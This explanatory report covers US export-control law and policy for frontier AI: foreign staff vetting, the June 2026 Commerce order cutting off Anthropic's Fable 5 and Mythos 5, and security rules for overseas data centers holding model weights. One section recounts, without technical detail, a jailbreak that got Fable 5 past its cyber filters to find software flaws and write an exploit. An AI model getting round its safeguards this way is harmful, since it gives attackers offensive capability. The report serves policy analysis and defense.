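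When the Senate version came out, *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (Office of Senator Dave McCormick, 2025) said the 2018 export law does not explicitly address remote access. This suggests that the June letter went beyond the department's existing powers, but doesn't prove it, because Congress sometimes legislates to remove doubt about a power an agency already has.

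In November 2026, BIS limited one kind of remote use without waiting for the bill. Its rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires a license to send advanced chips to overseas data centers that supply large amounts of computing power to companies based in China and other arms-embargoed countries. The license requirement applies to the physical chips, so the rule leaves open whether prompting a model is an export.

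### Technology control plans

Companies that employ foreign staff around controlled technology usually use a technology control plan to limit what those staff can access, even if the companies do no classified work. BIS looks for management commitment, physical and information security, personnel screening, training and self-evaluation, according to *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, a July 2026 Just Security proposal for adapting these plans to AI developers.

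In other industries, logging who opened which file is often enough because the file already contains the controlled information. A model can generate new information for each user, so under the proposal developers would log the prompts and answers themselves. They could use these logs to find and report violations, but not to undo a release.

Vetting would depend on what an employee can do:

- Most employees would need only a check of their immigration status and of government lists of restricted people.
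- Those who query unreleased models, or test them for dangerous cyber, chemical, biological or nuclear abilities, would also need a review of their ties to countries of concern.
- The few who could move raw weights or disable safeguards would face a detailed questionnaire and continuous vetting, based on the factors the government weighs for clearances.

In California, an employer that uses an outside firm for certain background investigations must tell the employee what the inquiry covers, get written permission and offer a copy of the report. A counterintelligence specialist told the Senate Judiciary Committee that these rules can prevent checks for foreign influence, since a company would not want to show the subject a counterintelligence assessment. Just Security suggests that the government could do the sensitive checks and give the developer only a recommendation. American agencies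 are likely to know less about staff in London than about staff in California, so this would work less well for the London staff.

Some people would still need licenses. The EAR has exceptions that let companies release certain technology to nationals of partner countries, but Just Security found no comparable exception for Chinese nationals. Each license application covers one person and includes a résumé, and the employee must stay away from the controlled work until BIS decides.

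The ITAR raises a further problem: a developer can't always know in advance what an answer will contain. If it contains technical data and the reader is Chinese, the developer could not realistically have obtained a license, because the State Department has a policy of denying such licenses. Just Security therefore suggests keeping Chinese employees away from work meant to draw out weapons information, such as some chemical and biological tests, while letting them use the model for other things. This seems sensible, but an innocent engineering question could still produce technical data, and the developer might learn of it only from the log.

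### A London team of three

Suppose the research team at an American developer's British subsidiary has three permanent employees: a British, a French and a Chinese national. Each has only one citizenship and no permanent residency in another country. All three need to query an unreleased model, read its training code and work with its weights on a server in London.

| Rules that apply | British national | French national | Chinese national |
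|---|---|---|---|
| EAR, with no license requirement for the model | Yes | Yes | Usually yes |
| EAR, with a license for the subsidiary | Yes | Yes | Only after a British clearance or successful screening, or with a separate license |
| ITAR | With a license or exemption | With a license or exemption | Very unlikely |
| Classification | No | No | No |

The first row probably describes how the law treats an ordinary commercial model today. The developer exports the weights and code to the United Kingdom, and the subsidiary releases them to two people from other countries. Neither step normally needs a license. The Chinese researcher's access could still be unlawful if the developer knew of a prohibited use, such as work for Chinese military intelligence.

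Now suppose BIS requires a license for the model everywhere. Nobody on the team, including the British researcher, can have the model until the subsidiary gets a license. The British researcher can then start work, subject to the license's conditions. France belongs to a group of favored countries called A:5, so section 734.20 of the EAR lets the subsidiary share the material with a permanent French employee in London without another license. The British researcher could also spend a few months in San Francisco, because BIS confirmed in an advisory opinion that a license for a foreign company covers its regular employees from the company's country while they are on temporary assignment in the United States.

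The same section gives the Chinese researcher two main routes. A security clearance from the British government would be enough if the subsidiary also had effective procedures against diversion. Without a clearance, the subsidiary could screen the researcher for "substantive contacts" with arms-embargoed countries, get a signed nondisclosure agreement, and keep records that BIS can inspect. Regular travel to China or continuing contact with people there creates a presumption of risk, though nationality alone is not a bar. Someone who visits their parents in China every year could easily fail the screening, and would then need a separate license. British discrimination law may also limit what the subsidiary can ask or do.

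The Chinese researcher may get access more easily in London than in San Francisco, because Section 734.20 covers only releases by organizations outside the United States. If the American parent hired the same person in California, it would have to apply for a deemed export license even if screening found no problems.

The ITAR would matter if the team tested whether the model could help design a weapon. The model's answers might then be technical data, in which case the developer would need a license or exemption to share them with the British and French researchers. Special arrangements for the United Kingdom might help the British researcher. The Chinese researcher would almost certainly have to stay out of the test. Changing nationality might not help, because under the ITAR a release counts as an export to every country where the recipient holds or has held citizenship, or holds permanent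 residency. Under the EAR, only the most recent citizenship or permanent residency counts, according to Boston College's *Key Definitions*. A researcher who had given up Chinese citizenship for British would therefore count as British under the EAR but as both Chinese and British under the ITAR.

If the government classified the model, nationality would no longer matter within the team. The clearance rules would shut out all three team members in London, even if the subsidiary had an export license.

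Mixed teams would be the hardest to manage. Three people who share a repository, a chat channel and a weekly call would struggle to keep part of the work from one of them. The developer could limit the whole team to what its Chinese member may see, or split the team and have the other two be careful about what they say in meetings. Either would probably be a greater daily burden than the license application.

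## What happened when Washington barred foreign access to two models in June 2026?

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a license before letting any foreign person use its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched both models off worldwide. The department made some exceptions two weeks later and lifted the order on June 30. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) called the order the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

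### From release to shutdown

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. The model is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic released it to the public on June 9 as Fable 5, with filters meant to block dangerous cyber work. It gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity, in a program called Project Glasswing. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*.

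Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's filters. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the jailbreak led the model to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, said that the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused.

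Anthropic received the order at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12, in an is-informed letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter required a license to export or transfer either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg story in News Times. Lutnick set no end date and threatened criminal and civil penalties. The law firm HSF Kramer reported that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply.

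The license requirement applied to Anthropic's own foreign employees, including those in San Francisco, and to sending the model weights to a server abroad. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone that evening. Its older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available, so the sales offices in Munich and Tokyo could still sell those.

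### The security reason and Anthropic's reply

Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get hold of the models, but his letter gave no details of the evidence. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking the model to read code and fix its flaws. Sacks said the same jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable.

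Anthropic then tested other models on the examples in Amazon's report. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 and other less capable models found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested could also reproduce the one exploit, even its own small Claude Haiku 4.5. If this is right, the order did little to keep that ability from Chinese intelligence, which could have used Kimi. However, Anthropic ran the tests itself, and they covered a single technique. They can't show how much more a skilled attacker could have extracted from the underlying model.

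More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts sided with Anthropic in an open letter that weekend. The government gave its fullest public defense a month later, before a House committee. A representative asked Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, about a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House. Kessler replied that the order was based on an evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call. According to S&P Global (2026), he added that such assessments are the job of another part of the department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models.

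Anthropic reported that CAISI's researchers had found Fable 5's safeguards extraordinarily strong, both before and after the company improved them. Commerce lifted the order after 18 days, so it is hard to justify the order on the grounds that even very strong filters were not enough for a model this capable. That reasoning would support restricting the model for as long as it had those abilities.

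### The legal grounds

Lutnick relied partly on section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the department set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before. Four House members from both parties wrote to ask whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process in the same section (Office of Representative Liccardo, 2026). Kessler later testified that no interagency review took place and that is-informed letters don't require one. His testimony explains how BIS normally sends such letters but doesn't clearly answer the question about section 4817.

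The other ground was section 744.22(b) of the EAR, which lets BIS tell a company that it needs a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* points out that is-informed letters are fairly routine. Chip companies get them about particular customers in China that may be involved in weapons programs, but a letter covering every foreigner in the world was new.

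Mayer Brown thought the models' reported hacking abilities gave the finding of risk some factual basis, but found no precedent for using such a finding against people in every country. Officials could respond that a Chinese intelligence officer can open an account from anywhere, so a ban limited to China would be easy to evade. That is a reasonable argument for strict checks on new customers, but a much less convincing one for cutting off a Canadian engineer whom Anthropic had already hired and screened.

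Lawyers also doubted that using a model is an export, given BIS's earlier opinions on cloud software. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that, as BIS explained in 2016, potential access to technology is not in itself a release, because nothing has yet revealed the technology. It also argues that a customer who prompts Fable 5 never sees its weights, design or source code.

The government might reply that customers can copy a model's abilities through distillation. But according to the essay, the deemed-export rule excludes object code even though engineers can sometimes work backward from it to the source code.

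The legal case for the ban was stronger for some foreign employees than for foreign customers. Harvard Law Review and Rozenshtein both describe the weights as the clearest example of controlled technology, and some of Anthropic's staff work with them directly. A court could therefore have rejected the ban on foreign customers and still upheld one on foreign researchers who handle the weights. Rozenshtein warned that such a ban might shut out some of the people needed to fix the problem that worried the government.

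### The exemptions of June 26

Anthropic negotiated over the order instead of suing. Co-founder Tom Brown met Lutnick and other senior officials, while chief executive Dario Amodei stayed in the background, according to Bloomberg's account in Fortune (2026).

In a second letter on June 26, Lutnick removed the license requirement for Anthropic's own foreign employees and for a list of approved organizations and their foreign employees. The change applied only to Mythos 5. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time. Anthropic described the approved organizations as American.

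The table shows how the published wording of the two letters applies to five people if using a model counts as an export, as the department assumed.

| Person | June 12 to 26, both models | After June 26, Mythos 5 | After June 26, Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss researcher on a work visa at Anthropic in San Francisco | License needed | Exempt | License needed |
| Swiss researcher at Anthropic in Zurich | License needed | Probably exempt | License needed |
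| American posted to Anthropic's London office | License needed | Unclear | License needed |
| Canadian employee of an approved organization | License needed | Exempt | License needed |
| Canadian employee of any other US company | License needed | License needed | License needed |

The Zurich researcher is probably exempt, but this is uncertain because the researcher may be employed by a Swiss subsidiary and not by Anthropic itself. The American in London needed a license at first because the order covered every destination as well as every foreigner. The exemption was for "foreign national employees", so read literally it left the American out, which the department presumably didn't intend.

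It is also odd that Anthropic's foreign staff regained access to Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, but not to Fable 5. The most likely reason is that officials could approve Mythos 5's short list of users one by one, while Fable 5 was a mass-market product.

### How the order ended

The department lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Anthropic restored access on July 1. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a small AI system that screens requests and answers. It blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time. Blocked requests go to the older Opus 4.8. The classifier also blocks harmless coding requests more often than before.

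The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* tied the decision to a set of security commitments. Anthropic promised to:

- give the government early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security;
- tell officials quickly about serious jailbreaks;
- provide staff and computing power for joint research;
- work toward a shared, voluntary security standard for the industry.

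The order had restricted access by nationality and place, but the published settlement was about testing and safeguards. None of these commitments concerns where Anthropic's researchers work, their nationality or where the company stores its weights.

As of June 30, Anthropic had restored Mythos 5 only to a set of US organizations and was still coordinating with the government on access for the other Glasswing partners, including the international ones. The government therefore still had a say in which foreigners could use the company's most sensitive model, even after the license requirement ended.

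### Staff and customers

Anthropic didn't explain in its two public statements how its foreign offices worked during the 18 days. A researcher in London or Zurich would have lost access to the newest models for testing, debugging or everyday coding, though staff could still use older models. Losing access for 18 days is an inconvenience, but a permanent ban would make it hard to keep a research group abroad, since its members couldn't run the models they were working on.

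Multinational customers faced a similar problem inside their own teams. The law firm Baker McKenzie advised companies to find out which team members in the United States could keep using a model if its developer restored it for US nationals only. It also suggested building in backup models, though it acknowledged that this could be expensive and inefficient. Even then, a company might have to split a project among people only some of whom could use the best model.

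The order also interrupted safety work. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, lost access to these two while evaluating them, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

Anthropic changed its privacy policy during the episode to let it collect data on users' citizenship and nationality. HSF Kramer presumed that the company did this to comply with the order. Anthropic would need such data to obey a similar order without blocking all users.

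### The Legion lawsuit

Legion LegalTech, a company in San Jose that makes drafting and case-management tools for lawyers, sued the government on June 23 in federal court in Washington. Legion built its product around Anthropic's models, and its software team includes Canadians working from Canada. It asked the court to cancel the order and planned to seek an injunction in the meantime.

Legion claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5 and argued that the order exceeded the Export Control Reform Act and the emergency economic powers law, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026). It also argued that the model and its answers are informational materials, which Congress has largely protected from sanctions under the emergency law. But Commerce had relied on the export statute, and Harvard Law Review notes that the regulations under that statute,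 the EAR, lack the same protection. They do exempt software that a company has distributed widely.

Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential". This may have been overstated, since Anthropic's older models were still available and Legion's complaint was mainly about losing the latest one, Fable 5. Its competitors in the United States had also lost that model. If Anthropic had been able to cut off only foreign users, Legion's Canadian developers would have fallen behind rivals with all-American teams, and its case for harm would have been stronger.

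Legion dropped the suit after Anthropic's models became available again, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), a notice from Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented Legion. The suit therefore produced no ruling on whether the Commerce Department can require a license for using a model, and the department withdrew its order without giving up its claim to that power.

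### Other models and other developers

The government asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6 but did not order it to, and on June 26 OpenAI released the model to a small group of partners. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) also describes this as a request. The public accounts mention no ban on OpenAI's foreign employees. A launch limited to a list of approved partners can still exclude most foreign customers, whatever their nationality.

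On August 3, five senators wrote to the administration about its restrictions on AI models (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026). They cited only the Anthropic order and the limited release of GPT-5.6. BIS doesn't publish is-informed letters, so another developer could have received one without the public knowing. A large shutdown would be difficult to hide, but a letter about one unreleased model or one foreign lab could easily go unnoticed.

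Kessler told the House committee that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary process in the June executive order. Spencer Fane argued that such pressure makes the voluntary framework coercive in practice. That seems right for any developer with many foreign users or employees, because a license requirement would hurt it within hours, while a court challenge would take much longer.

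### How far June is a guide to a permanent regime

The government cut off a developer's foreign staff in one evening. It didn't need a new law, a classified contract or the agreement of the State, Defense and Energy Departments, which normally review export license applications. Any foreign office of a US developer faces the same risk until a court or Congress limits the power.

The order is a poor guide to what a permanent system would contain. Officials wrote it as an emergency measure with no exception for allies, so a British government tester needed a license, as a Chinese military officer would. It also had no tiers by sensitivity, so a salesperson asking Fable 5 to draft an email came under the same requirement as an engineer copying its weights. Ordinary export rules treat favored countries more leniently, and a permanent system would probably do so too. It would also have to distinguish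 between using a model and holding its weights, or developers could hardly sell anything abroad.

An earlier dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon may have influenced the June order. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for fully autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance, and in March the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order. According to Rozenshtein, the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable cyber abilities. If the dispute did influence the decision, the order is weaker evidence of how Washington would treat Google or OpenAI.

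The June 26 exemptions may be a better clue. Officials restored access for Anthropic's foreign employees before they restored it for almost all foreign customers, which would make sense if they were willing to rely on an employer to vet its staff. But the exemptions were one step in a negotiation, and Anthropic may have needed those employees to repair the safeguards.

A future order could also be harder on foreign offices than this one. In June, American customers lost the models along with everyone else, which gave them a reason to press for a quick settlement. If developers learn to sort users by nationality, they could cut off only foreigners. The government would then face less pressure at home to lift the restriction, and staff in London and Zurich could be locked out for much longer than 18 days.

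## Which data centers abroad could hold frontier model weights?

Some data centers abroad already hold frontier model weights. A cloud company that runs an American model in Frankfurt for European customers needs a copy of the weights there. As of December 2026, no general US rule sets security conditions for such copies. A defense-style regime would probably still let developers run released models at well-secured sites in allied countries, but it would be much stricter about training and about models the developer hasn't released. Sites that a foreign government controls, directly or through a company close to it, would be the hardest to get approved.

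### What each kind of work puts on the site

A data center needs a full set of weights to train a model, to let researchers experiment with it, or to answer customers' questions. The other secrets on the site depend on which of these it does.

Training takes a very large cluster for weeks or months. The site holds the training code, the data, and checkpoints, which are saved copies of the partly trained model. Besides the risk of theft, a saboteur who altered the data or code could leave a flaw in every later copy of the model.

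Research on unreleased models may need fewer chips, but it exposes the newest weights, as well as prompts, logs and results that reveal how the developer works. This know-how is harder to protect than the weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that some of it can leak through a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen.

Serving customers exposes the fewest secrets per site, because the machines need only the finished weights and the customers' data. But it puts copies of the weights in the most places, and the machines have to accept requests from outside. Even if the model had already been released, a thief who took its weights could run it without the developer's filters or monitoring.

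### Who can reach the machines

Several companies may operate a single data center. BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) recognized that different parties may own the building, guard it, own the chips, run the digital security and use the computing power. According to Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats*, large technology companies usually dictate the physical protections they want and protect their own data, mainly with encryption.

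The table assumes that the operator runs the building and hardware, while the developer controls its own software. It is inferred from how data centers work, not taken from any US rule.

| Operator | Training | Research on unreleased models | Serving customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| US cloud company | Staff can reach the machines and network. An insider could steal checkpoints or corrupt the run | Staff can reach machines that hold the newest weights. Theft is the main risk | Local staff could steal released weights, or the host government could seize the machines |
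| Allied private firm | The firm controls entry and power, and may own the chips. A dispute, sale or bankruptcy could interrupt the run | Technicians whom Washington can't easily vet work next to the newest weights | Staff could steal released weights, and a failed contract could cause an outage |
| State-owned or state-linked partner | The state could sabotage or seize the cluster, or use the developer's need for it as leverage | An intelligence service could get long, quiet access to an unreleased model | The state could copy released weights or threaten to cut off service |

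US courts and regulators can reach an American cloud company directly, and the company can choose its own guards and technicians. But the host government still has legal powers over the company's building on its soil. Google both develops Gemini and owns many of the data centers, so it often has no separate cloud company to oversee.

With an allied private firm, the developer depends more on its contract. It can ask for a separate hall, its own locks and the right to inspect, but the firm's staff will still need to repair the cooling and replace broken machines. Even a trustworthy firm may have a different owner in three years.

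A state-linked partner is different because the same people may influence the landlord, the police and the power grid. If they broke the contract, the developer might win damages but would not necessarily get the machines back.

The more computing power a developer puts in one country, the more it depends on that country. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) warns that host states could use this dependence as leverage in a diplomatic dispute, because large sites are expensive to replace. A developer that serves customers from data centers in 20 countries can probably do without one of those countries for a while, but it could not do without Abu Dhabi if its only large training cluster were there.

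### What RAND's five levels require

The research organization RAND (2024) set out five levels of security for model weights in *Securing AI Model Weights*, after interviewing 32 experts from AI companies, government and the security industry. Level 1 uses ordinary commercial products and stops only trivial attackers. Each higher level adds measures to those of the level below.

| Level | Attacker it should usually stop | Measures that need control of the site | Technical measures |
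|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Guards, restricted entry and visitor logs | Encryption whenever weights move |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Frequent sweeps for intruders and hidden devices | Software that lets staff use the weights but makes copying hard |
| 4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | More guards and a ban on devices near the machines | Encrypted computation and hardware limits on outgoing data |
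| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Supervision of everyone who enters and rigorous device inspections | A completely isolated network and formal checks of key hardware |

A developer can install most of the technical measures in someone else's building, but it can't be sure of the site measures unless it controls physical access or trusts whoever does.

Level 5 also calls for protection equivalent to that for Top Secret/SCI material, which includes some of the US government's most sensitive secrets. If regulators copied the rule requiring classified material held abroad to stay on US-controlled premises, no commercial site overseas would qualify.

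RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet reach level 5, and that off-the-shelf products couldn't protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state. Any model that serves customers has to connect to the outside world, so a serving site in Virginia would fall short too. Moving every copy back to the United States would therefore not be enough by itself.

The experts agreed far more about the lower security levels than the higher ones. Some thought level 3 would be enough against any attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. They also disagreed about whether developers had to limit access to the weights to a few dozen people at most. A regulator who made level 4 or 5 a legal requirement would therefore be taking a position on a question that experts still dispute.

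### Can encryption make up for an untrusted landlord?

Encrypted computation, usually called confidential computing, is meant to protect data while a machine is using it. In outline, the chip uses a secret key stored inside it to prove that it is genuine and running approved software. The developer then sends encrypted weights, which the chip decrypts only inside protected memory. The landlord's administrators control the rest of the machine but see only encrypted data.

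This would help a great deal against a dishonest administrator in a rented data center, but it is less reliable against someone who can take the machine apart. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) notes that commercial systems are not designed to resist physical attacks. Part of the protection on Nvidia's Blackwell chips also depends on the processor in the host machine. The draft standard calls for AI chips that control access to their own memory, detect tampering and encrypt the links between them, but these features take years to develop.

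Encrypted computation therefore gives the least protection against a foreign partner state with skilled engineers and unlimited time alone with the hardware, which may be where it is needed most. It also cannot stop the data center's owner from cutting the power or keeping the machines.

Thiergart and colleagues worked with security staff from AI developers and others on a design that labs could be ready to use by 2028 or 2029. They assume an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, years of time and up to $1 billion. Their design puts the most sensitive weights in "weight enclaves", each within a single facility. A physical limit on outgoing bandwidth would make it impractical to send the weights out over the network even if other defenses failed. Larger transfers would require encrypted disks.

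The isolated network around these enclaves can include remote offices and other data centers if they meet physical standards based on those for rooms that hold US intelligence secrets. In principle, a London office could join it. But splitting one training run between, say, Texas and Norway might be infeasible, because the sites would need to exchange far more data than the limit allows. The draft leaves open whether encrypted long-distance links could be made safe enough to relax the limit.

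The US government has started with the technical side of data center security. In 2026 its standards institute, NIST, released draft guidance for AI data centers that is voluntary for private companies. The law firm Wiley's *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026) reports that the draft covers confidential computing and the risk of attackers intercepting traffic between training sites. NIST left buildings, perimeters, power, cooling and personnel to a related project, although foreign sites differ most from American ones in these areas.

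### The AI Diffusion Rule

The AI Diffusion Rule is the most detailed US framework for foreign data centers so far. BIS (2025) issued it in the last days of the Biden administration (90 Fed. Reg. 4544) but never enforced it. The rule controlled both chips and weights, so it covered building a foreign site as well as what a developer could put there.

The rule required a license to send certain model weights to any country. It applied to closed models, whose weights the developer hasn't published, if they were trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips* (2025) noted that no known open-weight model had been trained with that much computation at the time. Closed models less capable than the best open one were exempt, so the level at which a license was required would have risen as open models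 improved.

The US control also covered weights trained abroad on chips subject to US export rules. It would therefore usually have applied to a model that a London team trained itself, regardless of how much of the code was American.

Most American developers would not have needed individual licenses, because the rule made an exception for companies headquartered in the United States or 18 allies:

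- in Europe, Belgium, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain, Sweden and the United Kingdom;
- elsewhere, Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, South Korea and Taiwan.

These companies could keep weights almost anywhere outside Macau and the arms-embargoed countries, if the facility met the security conditions. Switzerland was not on the list, but an American developer could still have put weights on its own secure servers in Zurich. It would have needed a license to give them to a Swiss company, and BIS would have reviewed the application with a presumption of denial.

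The exemption for staff was broad. The license requirement did not apply when permanent employees of a company from one of the listed countries saw the weights, even if those employees were citizens of other countries. On a plain reading, the exemption would have covered a Chinese researcher at an American developer's London lab. The June 2026 order against Anthropic took the opposite approach and shut out even British staff.

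#### Where the computing power could go

Cloud companies could apply for a "universal" authorization to build data centers in many countries without separate chip licenses. An American company that held one had to obey three limits, according to the conditions BIS set:

| Location | Largest share of the company's AI computing power |
|---|---|
| All countries outside the United States | 50 percent |
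| All countries other than the United States and the 18 allies | 25 percent |
| Any single country in that last group | 7 percent |

The 7 percent limit would have mattered most for the Gulf. If all its chips were equally efficient, an American cloud company that wanted its own one-gigawatt site in Abu Dhabi would have needed about 14 gigawatts worldwide. The limits counted only chips the company owned, so chips a developer rented from G42 would not have counted toward the developer's limit, but G42 would have needed its own authorization or licenses.

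Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access to Frontier AI* (2025) found no precedent in the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) for such limits on the location of computing power. Export controls usually restrict where a company sends a product. These limits would also have required a company to keep a minimum share of its own equipment at home.

The conditions were stricter for training than for serving. An authorized company needed permission to train a covered model outside the United States and the 18 allies. It could serve customers there, and it could fine-tune a covered model there if the fine-tuning took no more than 25 percent of the operations used in the original training.

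#### The security conditions

The rule's conditions for storing weights abroad were unusually concrete. Among other things, a facility had to:

- meet FedRAMP High, the strictest standard for unclassified government cloud services, and have an accredited assessor certify this every year;
- keep weights on devices that no other organization used;
- have procedures against the seizure of chips, and mechanisms to detect tampering;
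- have no windows in the server core, and either constant guard patrols or a perimeter alarm with a 15-minute response;
- exclude from unescorted access anyone who had worked for the government, military or intelligence services of China or another arms-embargoed country.

The operator also had to limit how fast data could leave through any interface that reached the weights. Any interface through which someone could extract the full weights within six months had to be a narrow one, such as an API for sending prompts. For a two-terabyte model, that threshold is about 127 kilobytes per second. A busy serving site could easily send out more than that in ordinary answers, so the operator would have to examine what was leaving as well as how much.

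BIS borrowed its ownership test from the NISPOM rule but applied it only to influence from Macau and the arms-embargoed countries. A company would not have failed the test just because the Emirati state owned shares in it. The full test counts ownership by any foreign government, so a defense-style regime that used it would be much stricter for partners in the Gulf.

The conditions seem to cover most of level 3 on RAND's scale and parts of level 4. For example, they included FedRAMP High and limits on outgoing data, which appear in level 4, but did not clearly require encrypted computation. An approved site might have kept out criminals and some spies but still been vulnerable to a determined effort by its host.

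Companies were supposed to start complying with most of the rule on May 15, 2025, and with the main facility conditions in January 2026. After protests from industry and allied governments, BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. The conditions are useful as a draft, but because they were never enforced, nobody knows whether cloud companies could have met them on time or how BIS would have inspected sites abroad.

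### The chip rule of November 2026

BIS formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule on November 19, 2026, and replaced it with a narrower rule about chips. The new rule's main purpose is to stop Chinese companies from renting computing power abroad that they couldn't buy and import. Its restrictions depend on who the customers are and where they and their parent companies are headquartered.

An exporter needs a license if it knows that a data center will supply companies from Macau or an arms-embargoed country such as China with more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of chip speed. That equals about 760 of Nvidia's older H100 chips. According to Morrison Foerster, computing power at several sites is added together if the sites are linked and work as one. Commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops use, are exempt.

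The rule also applies if a data center takes on such customers after the chips arrive. Operators that already served them above the threshold need a license by February 17, 2027, to continue.

Exporters need a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because BIS thinks smugglers might divert them from there. Chips for companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is American are exempt, subject to reporting. Google can therefore keep equipping its own data center in Singapore. A local firm that buys chips to rent to several customers would usually need a license.

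None of this protects an American developer's weights from the people who run the data center. One in an allied country could have no Chinese customers, comply fully with the November rule and still have weak locks and unvetted technicians. The exception tied to secure storage disappeared along with the weight control.

The rule may still influence which data center operator a developer chooses. An operator that rents large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies could have trouble getting more American chips, and the developer might then not get the capacity it was promised. This risk gives developers a commercial reason to ask about an operator's other customers, but not about who controls access to the model weights.

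### Stargate in Abu Dhabi and Britain

Stargate is OpenAI's name for a group of very large data center projects. In May 2025, OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate UAE, a planned one-gigawatt site in Abu Dhabi. G42 would build it, and OpenAI and the American cloud company Oracle would operate it. The partners planned to open the first 200 megawatts in 2026.

The publicly described security terms are mostly about chips. In 2025 the Commerce Department said that American companies would operate the wider US–UAE project's data centers and that the UAE would align its national security rules with American ones to prevent diversion. That November the department approved the export of the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips to G42, subject to security and reporting requirements. It did not say in either announcement which model weights OpenAI could keep at the site.

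American operation is a real protection because OpenAI and Oracle would control the software and much of the daily work, although G42 would still build the data center and be its landlord. Under the Diffusion Rule, American operation might have been enough for OpenAI to store weights there if the site met the other conditions, but OpenAI would have needed permission to train a covered model there.

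The US has since made it easier to send chips to the UAE. *Commerce loosens export curbs on UAE, teeing up more high-tech sales* (Hawkins, 2026) reported that a rule that took effect on July 10 moved the country into a more favorable export tier with Japan and South Korea. The Emirati government and approved companies can now get AI chips without a license, but they remain subject to the November rule if they rent significant computing power to Chinese companies.

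The easing removes an obstacle to building the site, but it also removes a source of leverage for US officials. When each large shipment needs a license, officials can demand better security before they approve the next one. They can still revoke a company's approval, but that is a more drastic step and doesn't affect chips already in Abu Dhabi.

Stargate UK, which OpenAI announced in September 2025 with Nvidia and the British company Nscale, is much smaller. OpenAI planned to start with up to 8,000 chips and perhaps expand to 31,000, at sites including one near Newcastle. It wanted to run its models in Britain for customers such as public services and regulated companies, so the sites were meant for serving models, not frontier training. In April 2026 OpenAI put the project on hold, citing energy costs and regulation.

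Britain would be the easier case for security. Nscale is a private firm, the US and British governments have shared secrets for decades, and the planned work would have needed only finished models. But the published plans included little detail on who could enter the server halls or how OpenAI would protect its weights, and both matter even in a friendly country.

### The drone strikes in the Gulf

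On March 1, 2026, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon Web Services data centers in the Middle East, after the United States began the military operation Epic Fury. Amazon confirmed structural damage and power cuts, and the fire suppression systems caused water damage. According to Brookings, Iranian state media claimed that Iran had targeted the Bahrain site because it supported American military and intelligence work.

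Physical attack differs from the other risks because an honest landlord, vetted staff and perfect encryption would not have stopped the drones used in the strikes. American ownership may have made the buildings more attractive targets. Thick walls, underground halls and air defenses are possible but expensive, and they may fail against repeated swarms of cheap drones or attacks on the power supply.

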